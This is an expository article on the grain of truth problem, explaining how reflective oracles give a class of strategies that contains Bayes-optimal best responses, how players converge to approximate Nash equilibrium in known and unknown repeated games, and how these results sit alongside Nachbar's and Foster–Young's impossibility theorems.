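# Limit-computable solutions to the grain of truth problem: the work of Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor

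## The grain of truth problem and the 2016 solution

The grain of truth problem belongs to the theory of learning in games. It concerns players who meet repeatedly, do not know each other's strategies, and learn them by Bayesian inference. A strategy (called a policy in reinforcement learning) gives a probability for each action after each history of play. Each player starts with a prior, which spreads probability over the strategies the others might be following, and revises it as play goes on. A player cannot learn a strategy to which its prior gives zero probability. A prior contains a grain of truth if it gives positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually follow.

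The grain of truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best responses to players' beliefs over that class. If the class lacks these best responses, players who reason well end up using strategies their opponents had ruled out. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) found the first such class in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) filled in what the earlier paper had left out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

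### Players who model each other

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) uses the game of matching pennies to show that perfect mutual prediction fails even with unlimited computing power. Two players each show heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the coins match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs and each has the other's source code. If the first is going to play heads, the second can work this out and will play tails. But the first can work that out and will play tails too, which contradicts the starting assumption. If each program simply runs the other, both loop forever. A halting oracle, an imaginary device that tells whether any ordinary program ever stops, doesn't help, because the opponent is now a program with a halting oracle, which is not an ordinary program.

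Game theory usually avoids this regress by assuming that the players are at a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which nobody could do better by switching alone. That doesn't explain how players would come to play one particular equilibrium. Kalai and Lehrer (1993), in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, offered an answer for infinitely repeated games in which players know their own payoffs and hold private beliefs about everyone else's strategies. If each player maximises expected payoff, and each player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability under the strategies actually in use, then the players learn to predict the course of play and end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

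A grain of truth is enough to satisfy the condition, and a short calculation shows why it leads to learning. Suppose the prior gives weight *w* to the opponents' true strategies. Then the player's beliefs assign any history at least *w* times the probability that the true strategies assign it. Taking logarithms and summing over rounds shows that the player's total log loss exceeds that of the true strategies by at most ln(1/*w*). For a weight of one in a thousand, this bound is about 6.9 over the whole infinite game. Because the bound doesn't grow with the number of rounds, errors of a fixed size cannot continue in every round, so the errors, averaged over possible histories, shrink towards zero.

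None of this explains where suitable beliefs come from. The regress returns because each player's beliefs must cover a class of strategies wide enough to include the other players' strategies, which are themselves best responses to beliefs over the same class.

### A small class that works, and how it breaks

Leike and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players choose each round whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets 3/4; if both defect, each gets 1/4. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 and the cooperator gets 0.

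The class consists of grim-trigger strategies. Each cooperates until some round *t* or until the opponent defects, whichever comes first, and then defects forever. One strategy in the class has no round *t* and never defects first.

Whatever a player believes about which grim trigger strategy she faces, her best response is also a grim trigger. Once anyone has defected, every strategy in the class defects for good, so she gets 1/4 a round by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Before that, both players have always cooperated, and she only has to decide when to stop. Suppose she knew that her opponent would defect first in round 10. She should defect in round 9 and get 1 instead of 3/4. If she defected in round 8, she would gain 1/4 in that round but lose 3/4 in the next, where she would get 1/4 instead of 1. Waiting is therefore better as long as a payoff next round is worth more than a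 third of the same payoff now. If she is unsure when her opponent will defect, she cooperates until she thinks he is likely enough to defect soon, and then defects, which is again a grim trigger. Two such players either cooperate for ever or, after some finite time, both defect for ever.

Suppose the class also includes tit-for-tat, which cooperates in round 1 and then copies the opponent's last move, and a player is nearly sure that her opponent always defects, with almost all the remaining probability on tit-for-tat. She should defect in round 1. If her opponent cooperated in that round, she is probably facing tit-for-tat and should switch to cooperating. This lowers her payoff by 1/4 in round 2, when tit-for-tat punishes her defection, but raises it by 1/2 in every later round. Her best response is outside the enlarged class, because grim triggers never return to cooperating after a defection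 and tit-for-tat never opens with one. MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the announcement of the result by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor and Fallenstein worked, gives essentially this example. It adds that including the missing strategy tends only to create another missing best response.

### Why AIXI cannot be one of its own hypotheses

Adding strategies to a small class one at a time looks hopeless, so one might instead start with everything a computer can do. Solomonoff induction does this for prediction. It mixes all computable hypotheses about a sequence of symbols, giving less weight to those whose shortest programs are longer. AIXI, an ideal agent that Marcus Hutter proposed, extends this to action by choosing the actions with the highest expected reward under such a mixture of environments. A player built like AIXI has a grain of truth about every computable opponent,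 but not about another AIXI, because AIXI is not computable.

The obstacle already arises in the prediction half. Suppose a program could compute the mixture's predictions to any precision. Then a slightly longer program could compute them and print, at every step, the symbol to which the mixture gave the lower probability. Its output would be a computable sequence, hence one of the hypotheses, so the mixture would have to learn it with total error below a fixed bound. But the mixture would do no better than a coin toss at every step, so the first program cannot exist.

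How far out of reach a quantity lies is a matter of degree, and the later results depend on four of the degrees:

- *Computable*: a program prints the exact answer and stops, as with tit-for-tat's next move.
- *Estimable*: a program can get as close as one likes, to a precision chosen in advance, as with the square root of 1/2.
- *Lower semicomputable*: a program can approach the value from below, with no bound on the remaining error. An example is the probability that a given coin-flipping program ever halts: run it for longer and longer and add up the cases that have halted so far.
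- *Limit-computable*: a program's answers converge to the right value, but they may move up and down on the way and nobody knows when they are close. The probability that Solomonoff induction gives to the next symbol is an example, since it is a ratio of two numbers that are each only lower semicomputable.

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not limit-computable, although there is a limit-computable version that comes within any chosen ε of the best expected reward. The environments AIXI considers are at worst lower semicomputable, so AIXI is harder to compute than any of them. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor (2015), in *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI*, called this "a pretty fundamental flaw" in what was otherwise the closest thing to a definition of optimal learning in the real world, since the real world does contain other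 equally powerful reasoners.

Extra computing power does not close the gap. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, a project that Wyeth co-mentored, points out that if all the hypotheses can consult a deterministic oracle, programs with that oracle still cannot compute the best mixture over them. A stronger oracle makes this mixture computable, but it also enlarges the class of hypotheses, and the best mixture over the larger class is again uncomputable with that oracle.

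### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano's way out was to give up determinism. A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that can flip coins and can consult the very same oracle. Take such a program *T* with two possible outputs, 0 and 1. A query consists of *T*, the history that *T* receives as input, and a fraction *p*; the question is, roughly, whether *T* outputs 1 with probability greater than *p*. In the form that Kusum and the 2025 paper use, an oracle is reflective if every program and history has a cut-off *q* such that:

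- the oracle answers 1 whenever *p* is below *q*, and 0 whenever *p* is above *q*;
- at *p* = *q* exactly, the oracle may answer at random, with any bias;
- *q* is at least the probability that *T* outputs 1, and at most one minus the probability that *T* outputs 0.

If *T* is certain to halt with an output, the two bounds in the last condition are equal, and *q* is the probability that *T* outputs 1.

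The obvious threat to such an oracle is a program that queries it about the program's own output and then does the opposite. Such a program can be written because programs can obtain their own source code. Let *T* be a program that queries whether *T* outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is 1 and 1 if the answer is 0. Let *a* be the probability that the oracle answers 1. Then *T* outputs 1 with probability 1 − *a*, and since *T* always halts, *q* = 1 − *a*.

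If *q* were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, so *a* = 1 and *q* = 0, a contradiction. If *q* were below 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, so *a* = 0 and *q* = 1, again a contradiction. Therefore *q* = 1/2 and *a* = 1/2. This is consistent because 1/2 is the one value of *q* at which the rules let the oracle randomise on this query. Every reflective oracle must therefore answer this query with a fair coin flip, and the program outputs each symbol half the time.

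The randomness makes the oracle less powerful. Leike and colleagues proved that no program can use reflective oracles to decide whether other programs halt, which is surprising at first because a reflective oracle gives definite answers about what programs output.

Programs that may run forever need one more step, called completion. Suppose *T* outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2, and otherwise never stops. The conditions then allow any cut-off *q* from 0.5 to 0.8. Each oracle has a specific cut-off, say 0.6, which divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs, so *T* now counts as giving 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 with probability 0.4. Any program with access to the oracle can estimate these completed probabilities by bisection. It queries *p* = 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and so on, and twenty queries determine *q* to within about a millionth.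 If a query hits *q* exactly, the answer is random, but the search still converges to *q*. The program never runs *T* during the search, so it cannot get caught in a loop.

Completion also removes the need to pick out the programs that define proper probabilities. No program can list exactly those programs, because that would require deciding which programs halt. With completion, every program defines proper probabilities, so a list of all programs is enough.

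### From one-shot games to the grain of truth

The 2015 paper by Fallenstein and colleagues proved that reflective oracles exist, imposing the conditions only for programs certain to halt, and applied them to games played once. In matching pennies, count a win as 1 and a loss as 0, and let *h* be the probability that the second player shows heads. Heads is then worth *h* to the first player and tails 1 − *h*. The first player's program specifies a coin that lands 1 with probability one half plus half the difference between these values, which equals *h*. The program queries the oracle on whether that probability exceeds 1/2, and shows heads if the answer is 1. The second player's program does the same with the roles reversed. Each program makes one oracle call and halts. The oracle's answers are consistent only if both players show heads half the time, which is the game's only Nash equilibrium.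 The same construction gives a Nash equilibrium in any finite one-shot game with rational payoffs, and each equilibrium of the game comes from some reflective oracle.

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor then replaced the ordinary programs in AIXI's list of environments with programs that can consult a reflective oracle, and showed that the resulting agent, reflective AIXI, is itself such a program. Reflective AIXI can therefore consider environments that contain copies of itself.

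Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein used these pieces to solve Kalai and Lehrer's problem. Their class of environments consists of all coin-flipping programs with access to a fixed reflective oracle, after completion. A Bayesian mixture over the class, once completed, also belongs to the class. For each member, the mixture gives every history at least a fixed positive fraction of the probability that the member gives it. A program with the oracle can also carry out best responses to such mixtures. The class therefore contains every computable strategy and the Bayes-optimal ones, so the step that failed for tit-for-tat works here. They also replaced a non-constructive existence proof, which relied on the axiom of choice, with one that yields a limit-computable reflective oracle. They showed that in games whose rules the players do not know, Bayes-optimal players can fail to learn to act well, while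 players converge to approximate equilibrium if they use Thompson sampling, which means acting for a while on one hypothesis drawn from their current beliefs.

The 2016 paper gave the least attention to the setting in which Kalai and Lehrer had posed the problem, a repeated game with known payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote that paper, note that it only suggested that reflective oracles could meet Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. It gave no proof and did not explicitly construct the class of strategies that a proof would need. It also required every player to know that the others are Bayesian, which turns out to be unnecessary. Its definitions covered only two-symbol alphabets, with no easy extension to larger ones, so strictly speaking its players had only two actions. The 2025 paper supplies the class and the convergence proof for known games, extends reflective oracles to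 any finite alphabet, and adds an application to agents that predict their own actions.

The paper appeared on arXiv in August 2025. Wyeth has described it as basically a "journal version" of the 2016 paper, though no journal had yet published it because peer review is slow. He has posted one erratum, which removes a stray mention of oracle access from the proof of an appendix theorem. In spring 2026 the bibliographic indexes IDEAS and dblp still listed the paper only as a preprint. Wyeth presented the same results that May in a doctoral seminar at the University of Waterloo, *The Grain of Truth Problem for (Bayesian) Game Theory and Reinforcement Learning* (Wyeth, 2026). Kusum's work later that year takes its optimal predictor from the paper's construction.

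## Players who know the game: convergence and the impossibility theorems

In Kalai and Lehrer's repeated games, each player sees every past action but need not know the other players' payoffs. To apply their convergence theorem, Wyeth and colleagues need a class of strategies, a belief that covers the whole class, and best responses to that belief that also belong to the class. Their class is the set of oracle-computable strategies, those that a coin-flipping program can carry out with access to one fixed reflective oracle. A program can list them all, because completion turns every program into a proper strategy and doesn't change programs that always choose an action.

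### Best responses inside the class

For each player, the game and the other players' strategies form a single environment that returns observations and payoffs in response to her actions. Given programs for the game and the strategies, another program with the oracle can estimate this environment's probabilities. It can also estimate the value of an action, which is the expected discounted payoff from taking that action now and playing optimally afterwards, on a scale from 0 to 1. It does this by looking a finite number of rounds ahead and ignoring later payoffs. If each round of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by 0.9, looking 50 rounds ahead leaves an error of at most about 0.005.

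Good estimates are enough to find the better of two actions when their values differ. When the values are equal, the program would go on refining its estimates forever without finding out whether there is a difference. The oracle gets round this in the same way as in one-shot matching pennies. For two actions α and β with values V(α) and V(β), the program specifies a coin that shows α with probability

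½[V(α) − V(β) + 1]

and asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. If V(α) = 0.7 and V(β) = 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle must answer yes and the player takes α. If both values are 0.7, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because both actions are optimal. With more than two actions, the program compares each in turn with the best so far. So whenever a program with the oracle can estimate an environment's probabilities, some best response to that environment is oracle-computable (Theorem 18).

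This procedure is itself a program that takes programs for the game and for everyone's strategies and returns a best response for any chosen player. Since programs can obtain their own source code, each player can run a program that applies the procedure to a group in which everybody runs that same program. This program does not loop, because it only queries the oracle about the other players' programs and never runs them. The resulting strategies are best responses to one another, so they form a Nash equilibrium (Theorem 19). They are optimal even after histories that they never produce, so the equilibrium is subgame perfect, and no player relies on a threat that she would not want to carry out. Unlike Kalai and Lehrer's players, who have to learn each other's strategies, these players know them from the start.

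### A belief that covers the whole class

A belief about an opponent gives a probability to each of the opponent's possible next actions after each history, so mathematically it is a strategy. The obvious belief is a weighted mixture of all the strategies on the list. If the weights sum to one and a program can estimate them to any precision, this mixture is oracle-computable and needs no further construction.

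The simplicity-based weights of Solomonoff induction are less convenient because they are only lower semicomputable and sum to less than one. The mixture's probability for the next action is the probability of the history with that action added, divided by the probability of the history alone. As the computation runs, its estimates of these two probabilities can only rise, but their ratio can fall, for example from 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 to 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. By then, a program that chooses actions by drawing a random number may have already assigned 40% of the possible draws to that action, and it cannot reassign them.

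Wyeth and colleagues repair this with a program *Q* that consults the oracle about itself. *Q* replaces the denominator with the completed probability that *Q* itself gives to the history so far. It can estimate this number to any precision by bisection, without running itself. The numerator still rises, but because *Q* can estimate the denominator this closely, it can approach the quotient from below and choose actions accordingly. Where the quotients for the actions add up to less than one, the oracle assigns the remaining probability. The completed strategy is the dominant mixture, written ζ (zeta).

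Its defining property takes one line to check. Write *w* for the weight of a strategy π, and π(*h*) for the probability that π gives to the player's actions in a history *h*. After *h*, *Q* plays action *a* with probability equal to the sum of *w*π(*ha*)/ζ(*h*) over all strategies π in the class, and completion can only raise this. Multiplying by ζ(*h*) gives

ζ(*ha*) ≥ Σ *w*π(*ha*) ≥ *w*π(*ha*).

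So for every π in the class, ζ gives each history at least *w* times the probability that π gives it, and ζ is itself in the class (Theorem 20). "Dominant" here is unrelated to dominant strategies in game theory.

The logarithmic bound on prediction loss that comes with a grain of truth therefore holds for every opponent in the class. If the opponent's strategy has weight 2⁻¹⁰, a player who predicts with ζ loses at most 10 bits more than one who knew the strategy from the start. Against a deterministic opponent, this is the same loss as predicting heads and tails with equal probability for ten rounds.

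### Convergence, and where the randomness comes from

The conditions of Kalai and Lehrer's theorem are now met. Suppose that a computable game repeats forever, that each player believes each opponent is playing ζ, and that each plays an oracle-computable best response to this belief. Then for every ε > 0, with probability one, the players play ε-like an ε-Nash equilibrium from some time on (Theorem 21). In an ε-Nash equilibrium, no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy alone. Playing ε-like it means, roughly, that with high probability the ways play might continue are about as likely as they would be under the equilibrium.

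The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach, and there are usually many when players are patient. The players also don't have to learn each other's full strategies. Nachbar's survey *Belief Learning* points out that in such models a player's expectations about how her opponent would react to a deviation can stay badly wrong forever, as long as nobody deviates.

In matching pennies, with players who care almost only about the current round, Theorem 21 implies that both end up showing heads about half the time. A player who maximises expected payoff never has to randomise, and does so only if both sides of the coin are worth exactly the same to her. But each player has learned to predict the other, so if either were certain to show one particular side, the contradiction that arises between deterministic programs would return. Both can predict well only if they randomise,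 so the two sides must have equal value for each player.

Such exact ties can occur because the oracle influences the forecasts. The mixture ζ covers all programs, including those that sometimes fail to halt. Suppose that after some history the programs that halt contribute 0.47 to heads and 0.49 to tails, leaving 0.04 unassigned. An oracle that adds 0.03 to heads and 0.01 to tails brings the forecast to exactly 1/2. The oracle can then answer the player's query at random, so her action is random too.

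### Nachbar's theorem and the missing deterministic strategies

Economists had good reason to think that no such class existed. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, argued that prediction and optimisation are in tension, and illustrated this with a small class for matching pennies. Each player believes that the other always shows heads, always shows tails, or tosses a fair coin every round, and gives some weight to each possibility. Bayesian players can learn to predict any of the three strategies. But a best response has to exploit what the player learns, which none of the three does. One such response is to show either side in round 1 and then always show whatever beats the opponent's first move. If both players do this, they repeat the same pair of actions from round 2 onwards, whereas in equilibrium they would both toss a fair coin every round.

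The same paper proved a general theorem to this effect. Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, which *Econometrica* published in 2005, extended it to players who randomise and also optimise only approximately. In the terms that Wyeth and colleagues use, no class of strategies can have all of the following properties:

- *Learnability*: players learn to predict each other whenever both use strategies from the class.
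- *Caution and symmetry*: if a strategy is in the class, so are trivial variants of it, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped, and they are open to both players.
- *Purity*: for every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed positive probability.
- *Consistency*: each player has an ε-best response to her belief in the class, for every ε > 0.

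The theorem applies to games in which the players are impatient enough and neither has a weakly dominant action, meaning one that is at least as good as any other whatever the opponent does. In matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many coordination games, it holds however patient the players are. It does not cover the repeated prisoner's dilemma, because defecting is dominant.

The proof gives each deterministic strategy what Nachbar calls an evil twin. In matching pennies, the twin of a first player's strategy is a strategy for the second player that shows the opposite side in every round, so the first player never wins. Caution and symmetry put the twin in the class, and learnability means she would come to predict it. She would then see that her strategy was losing every round when tossing a coin would win half of them. So no deterministic strategy in the class can be a best response.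 Randomising doesn't help, because if a strategy that randomises is optimal, so is any deterministic strategy that picks only from the actions it plays. Purity puts one of those deterministic strategies in the class, where none can be optimal.

The class of oracle-computable strategies is learnable and consistent, and it contains every computable variant of its members, but it violates purity. Wyeth and colleagues show this with a diagonal strategy that works through a list *T*₁, *T*₂, … of all programs. In round *t* it queries the oracle on whether *T*ₜ shows heads with probability greater than 1/2, given the history so far, and then does the opposite. If *T*ₜ is a deterministic strategy, the diagonal strategy certainly differs from it in round *t*. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so each one at some point takes an action to which the diagonal strategy gives probability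 zero. The diagonal strategy is also on the list, and in the round that matches its own position it must show heads with probability exactly 1/2.

Nachbar gives the strategies of ordinary programs, with or without coin flips, as a class that satisfies purity as well as caution and symmetry. An ordinary program can make a coin-flipping strategy deterministic by estimating the probability of heads to within 0.05 and showing heads if the estimate is at least 1/2. The action it picks always has a probability of at least 0.45 under the original strategy. A program with a reflective oracle has to make such estimates through queries that the oracle may answer at random, so its pick may be random too. The evil-twin argument still applies to the deterministic strategies in the oracle class, so none of them is a best response to ζ in matching pennies. Deterministic best responses exist, but they all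 lie outside the oracle class.

Nachbar defended purity by arguing that a randomising strategy is more complicated than some deterministic strategy within it, so a player who thinks the first possible should allow for the second. This is false for oracle programs, because no program with the same oracle carries out a deterministic version of the diagonal strategy. His broader reading of the theorem, that beliefs satisfying learnability and consistency must exclude strategies a cautious player would consider, is harder to dismiss. On this reading, the players are already partly in equilibrium before they start to learn. The oracle they all share is an obvious candidate for the source of that prior coordination.

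Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, objects to learnability instead. In a coordination game where the players score only if they show different sides, the evil twin of a player who always shows heads also always shows heads, so neither scores. An opponent who optimised and predicted well would not keep doing that, so players do not need to be able to learn it. Norman requires only that players learn to predict the play that results when both optimise, and proves that this, together with consistency, is enough for convergence to approximate equilibrium. In coordination games, the result applies even to players who spread their beliefs evenly over all strategies with a known limit on memory. In matching pennies, the evil twin wins every round, so an optimising opponent might well play it, and for impatient players the conflict remains. Norman's impossibility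 result for this case still assumes purity, so it does not rule out the convergence that Wyeth and colleagues prove for the same game.

### Payoffs drawn at random

Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, make no assumptions about which strategies the players consider possible. They start from a two-player zero-sum game, such as matching pennies, in which every equilibrium gives every action positive probability. Before play begins, each payoff is changed by a small random amount drawn from a continuous density. The players know the density and their own payoffs but not each other's, and the game then repeats forever. If the range of the random amounts is small enough, then for almost all draws, with probability one, at least one player never learns to predict and play fails to come close to equilibrium. This holds for any discounting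 and any method of forecasting from observed actions.

They illustrate it with a version of matching pennies played for snacks, in which one player or the other buys an ice cream cone, a milk shake, a coke or a bag of chips, depending on the outcome. Suppose that after ten rounds the second player, B, expects heads with probability 0.127. If she cares only about the current round, she will randomise only if

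0.127 *u*(buy cone) + 0.873 *u*(eat chips) = 0.127 *u*(drink coke) + 0.873 *u*(buy shake),

where *u* is the value she puts on each outcome. Ten rounds can produce only finitely many histories, so there are only finitely many forecasts she could hold at that point, and randomly drawn values satisfy one of the corresponding equations with probability zero. Since good prediction requires somebody to randomise, it fails. Patient players are harder to deal with. Foster and Young spend most of their proof showing that good prediction would force both players to randomise for many rounds in a row. The condition for indifference is then no longer linear in the payoffs, but they show that it still almost never holds.

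Wyeth and colleagues reply that arbitrary real payoffs do not belong in their setting, where the class of strategies is countable, and that the oracle can make the values of two actions exactly equal. Both points are correct, but they limit where Foster and Young's theorem applies rather than refute it. Neither paper spells this out, but it follows from a short counting argument. There are only countably many programs, so there are only countably many computable payoffs, and a continuous density gives any countable set probability zero. If the oracle is fixed, both players believe ζ, and the payoffs are drawn from such a density, then the players' forecasts depend only on past actions, as Foster and Young require, so the theorem applies to them. Theorem 21 covers the exceptional payoffs that the words "almost all" leave out.

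Choosing the oracle after the payoffs are drawn would violate Foster and Young's set-up, because the forecasts would then depend on payoffs that are supposed to be private. Wyeth and colleagues note that every probability distribution is computable with some reflective oracle, so a suitable oracle could presumably encode the payoffs.

How much the exceptions matter depends on where payoffs come from. Prizes in whole cents and scores assigned by a computer are computable. *Belief Learning* makes the same distinction without mentioning computation. If the actual payoffs had positive probability at the outset, as they would on any finite grid, players who optimise and learn to predict do end up randomising in matching pennies. If payoffs have a continuous density, each player's exact payoffs determine her choice, but it looks random to an opponent who does not know them. Nyarko, in *The Truth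 is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argues that in games with private information one should look for equilibrium in the players' beliefs rather than their true strategies, and that this removes the conflict between optimisation and prediction.

Foster and Young's theorem also depends on perfect optimisation. Norman reports that in 2015 Noguchi found priors that make play converge, in a weak sense, to approximate equilibrium in any finite game with perturbed payoffs, as long as players respond smoothly and nearly optimally and a complexity condition holds. A player who moves gradually from tails to heads as her forecast passes 1/2 does not need an exact tie to randomise, because she does so over a range of forecasts.

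## Players who do not know the game, and how far the solution can be computed

In an unknown game a player has to learn the rules as well as the other players' strategies, and a grain of truth no longer guarantees that she will play well. Suppose she earns 1/2 per round as long as she doesn't pull a lever. Pulling it once permanently sets her payoff to either 1 or 0 per round, and she doesn't know which. She gives probability 0.2 to 1 and 0.8 to 0, so she expects 0.2 per round if she pulls the lever and 0.5 if she doesn't. She can't learn which payoff it gives without pulling it, so her beliefs about it never change and she never pulls it. If the lever would have set her payoff to 1, she forever earns half of what she could, even though her prior gave the truth a weight of 0.2 and she correctly predicts every payoff she receives.

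*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* traces this failure to environments in which one wrong action can lose value permanently. A Bayes-optimal player avoids actions she thinks are dangerous, so she never collects the evidence that would correct her prior. The same caution does less harm in Kalai and Lehrer's games, where players know the rules. There she can stay wrong only about how opponents would react to a deviation, and in some equilibrium they would react as she fears, so play still looks like an equilibrium. When she doesn't know the rules, she may fear a loss that no opponent could inflict.

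### A stronger grain of truth

For known games, Wyeth and colleagues require only that a player's beliefs give positive probability to every event that has positive probability in actual play. For unknown games, they define a strong grain of truth, which concerns the player's subjective environment, meaning the game together with the other players' strategies. Her beliefs must be a weighted list of environments, with positive weight on every environment that can arise from the given classes of games and strategies. The class of strategies must also contain a best response to her beliefs. The positive weights ensure that her beliefs give every history at least a fixed fraction of its true probability. The weaker condition for known games guarantees no such minimum, so the fraction can be arbitrarily small for some histories.

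Their list contains, after completion, every environment that a probabilistic program can run with access to the shared oracle. Any computable game played against oracle-computable opponents produces an environment on this list (Theorem 25), so a player doesn't need to know how many opponents she has, or whether she has any. To her, an opponent who learns and adapts is an environment whose responses depend on a long history. If she knows more, she can restrict the list to combinations of games and strategies, and her prior over these combinations can allow for collusion between opponents. The full list includes every estimable environment and some that no ordinary program can estimate. With a suitable oracle, all of them are limit-computable (Theorem 28).

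### Thompson sampling

A player who uses Thompson sampling divides the game into blocks. At the start of each block, she draws an environment at random according to her current beliefs and follows an optimal strategy for that environment until the block ends. She then draws again from her updated beliefs.

Each block lasts for one effective horizon, which is the number of rounds after which the remaining rounds carry at most a fraction ε of the total weight. If each round of delay multiplies a payoff's weight by 0.9, the fraction left after *k* rounds is 0.9ᵏ, so the effective horizon is 7 rounds for ε = 1/2 and 22 rounds for ε = 0.1. Shorter blocks would cut off plans that lower payoffs at first and raise them later. In the theory, ε must shrink towards zero as play goes on, so the blocks get longer.

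In the lever example, such a player draws the good environment in one block out of five on average, and she pulls the lever when she does. The probability that she hasn't pulled it after ten blocks is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

Leike, Lattimore, Orseau and Hutter had already proved that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean for a single agent. This means that in every environment on the list, the expected gap between the best value available from the current history and the value of the agent's own strategy shrinks to zero. Wyeth and colleagues can apply this result to each player separately, because the other players are part of that player's environment. A small expected gap makes a large gap unlikely. For example, if the expected gap is 0.001, the probability of a gap of 0.05 or more is at most 2%. So if every player uses an asymptotically optimal strategy, then for every ε >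 0 the probability that each is playing an ε-best response tends to 1 (Theorem 24).

This result is in one way stronger than the convergence of Bayesian players in known games, because each player's strategy is nearly as good as any alternative against the others' actual strategies. In known games, play only has to resemble an equilibrium, and mistaken fears can persist. The result is weaker in another way, because players in a known game eventually settle down for good, while a Thompson sampler may keep drawing a wrong environment and acting on it for a whole block, though less and less often.

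Each player's strategy must be oracle-computable, or it would not be on the other players' lists. A strategy depends only on the history, which does not record which environment the player drew at the start of the block. The program that computes the strategy therefore averages over all the environments the player might have drawn. It weights each environment by the player's belief in it at the start of the block and by how likely the optimal strategy for that environment was to produce the actions taken since. A program with the oracle can do this if it can estimate the prior and the discount weights, and if the prior sums to one (Theorem 26).

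With a limit-computable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable too. Theorem 27 states that there are limit-computable strategies such that, in every computable game, the probability that each player is playing an ε-best response tends to 1. These strategies are fixed before the game is chosen and work unchanged in every computable game with the given sets of actions and observations, unlike the equilibrium strategies for known games, which were built from a program for the particular game. The theorem gives no bound on how long the convergence takes.

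### What the result leaves out

The prior must sum to one, which excludes the usual simplicity prior. If a player tried to draw an environment from the simplicity prior, the draw would sometimes never finish.

Completion doesn't solve this problem, because Thompson sampling requires the individual weights and completing a defective mixture gives only a proper forecast. The oracle could complete each weight separately, but Wyeth and colleagues point out that the completed weights might not sum to one. A proper forecast is enough for Kusum to predict with simplicity weights. It is also enough for Bayes-optimal play, since Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that the Bayes-optimal strategy is oracle-computable for every lower semicomputable prior.

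The convergence theorem still holds, because it does not require the simplicity prior. For example, one can give the *i*-th program on the list a weight of 1/(*i*(*i* + 1)). These weights are easy to compute and sum to one, and the thousandth program still gets a weight of about one in a million. However, the player loses the simplicity prior's preference for environments with short descriptions, regardless of their position on the list.

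A more serious limitation is that asymptotic optimality compares a player's strategy with the best one available from the history she has already reached. If the lever is ruinous, a Thompson sampler will eventually draw the good environment, pull the lever and earn nothing from then on. Every strategy is then worth 0, so hers counts as optimal.

Any other asymptotically optimal strategy would do the same. The good and ruinous environments look alike until somebody pulls the lever, so a strategy is equally likely to pull it in both. It must eventually pull with probability one to be asymptotically optimal in the good environment, so it also does so in the ruinous one. No strategy can therefore be sure of finding good levers while staying safe from ruinous ones.

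Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematics of AI alignment, objects that Thompson sampling sacrifices many horizons before it converges. In the lever example, the player can lose nearly all of the game's initial value before she converges, even when nothing goes wrong. With a weight of 0.2 on the good environment, she waits four blocks on average before pulling. Even if every block lasted only seven rounds, that would be 28 rounds. With a discount of 0.9, everything after round 28 makes up only about 5% of what the game was worth to her at the start.

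Kosoy thought that gentler exploration might be possible under some assumptions, and proposed using incomplete models, which constrain what can happen without giving a probability to everything. Such a model might require the second of two bits to be the opposite of the first, but leave the first unconstrained. The player then chooses the strategy that minimises her largest possible regret, which is how far she falls short of the best strategy for the true probabilities. If she has no probabilities for the two kinds of lever, one solution is to toss a coin at the start and pull if it shows heads. Her expected regret is then 1/4 for either kind, compared with a possible 1/2 if she definitely pulls or definitely doesn't. The rule makes her explore, but it still exposes her to ruin half the time. Kosoy offered the approach as a research programme, in which convergence to equilibrium was still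 to be proved.

### Computing an oracle in the limit

The limit-computable strategies depend on an oracle that a program can approximate. The 2016 paper constructs such an oracle by searching through partial oracles. A *k*-partial oracle covers only the first *k* queries on a list of all possible queries. For each of these, its probability of answering 1 is a multiple of 2⁻ᵏ.

To check a partial oracle, the search runs the programs in those *k* queries for up to *k* steps each, with every possible sequence of coin flips. In the version by Wyeth and colleagues, whenever a program makes one of the first *k* queries to the oracle, the check reduces the probability of each answer by 2⁻ᵏ and abandons the run with the remaining probability. It also abandons the run if the program makes a later query. The check can therefore only underestimate how often a program produces each output. The search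 rejects a partial oracle if even these underestimates contradict its answers.

The earlier program queries the oracle on whether the program itself outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then does the opposite. If the partial oracle answers 1 with probability *a*, the check computes a probability of 1 − *a* − 2⁻ᵏ for output 1 and *a* − 2⁻ᵏ for output 0. If either number exceeds 1/2, the rules require a definite answer that this partial oracle doesn't give, so it fails. Once *k* is large enough for the program to finish, the only values of *a* that pass are 1/2 and its two neighbours on the grid.

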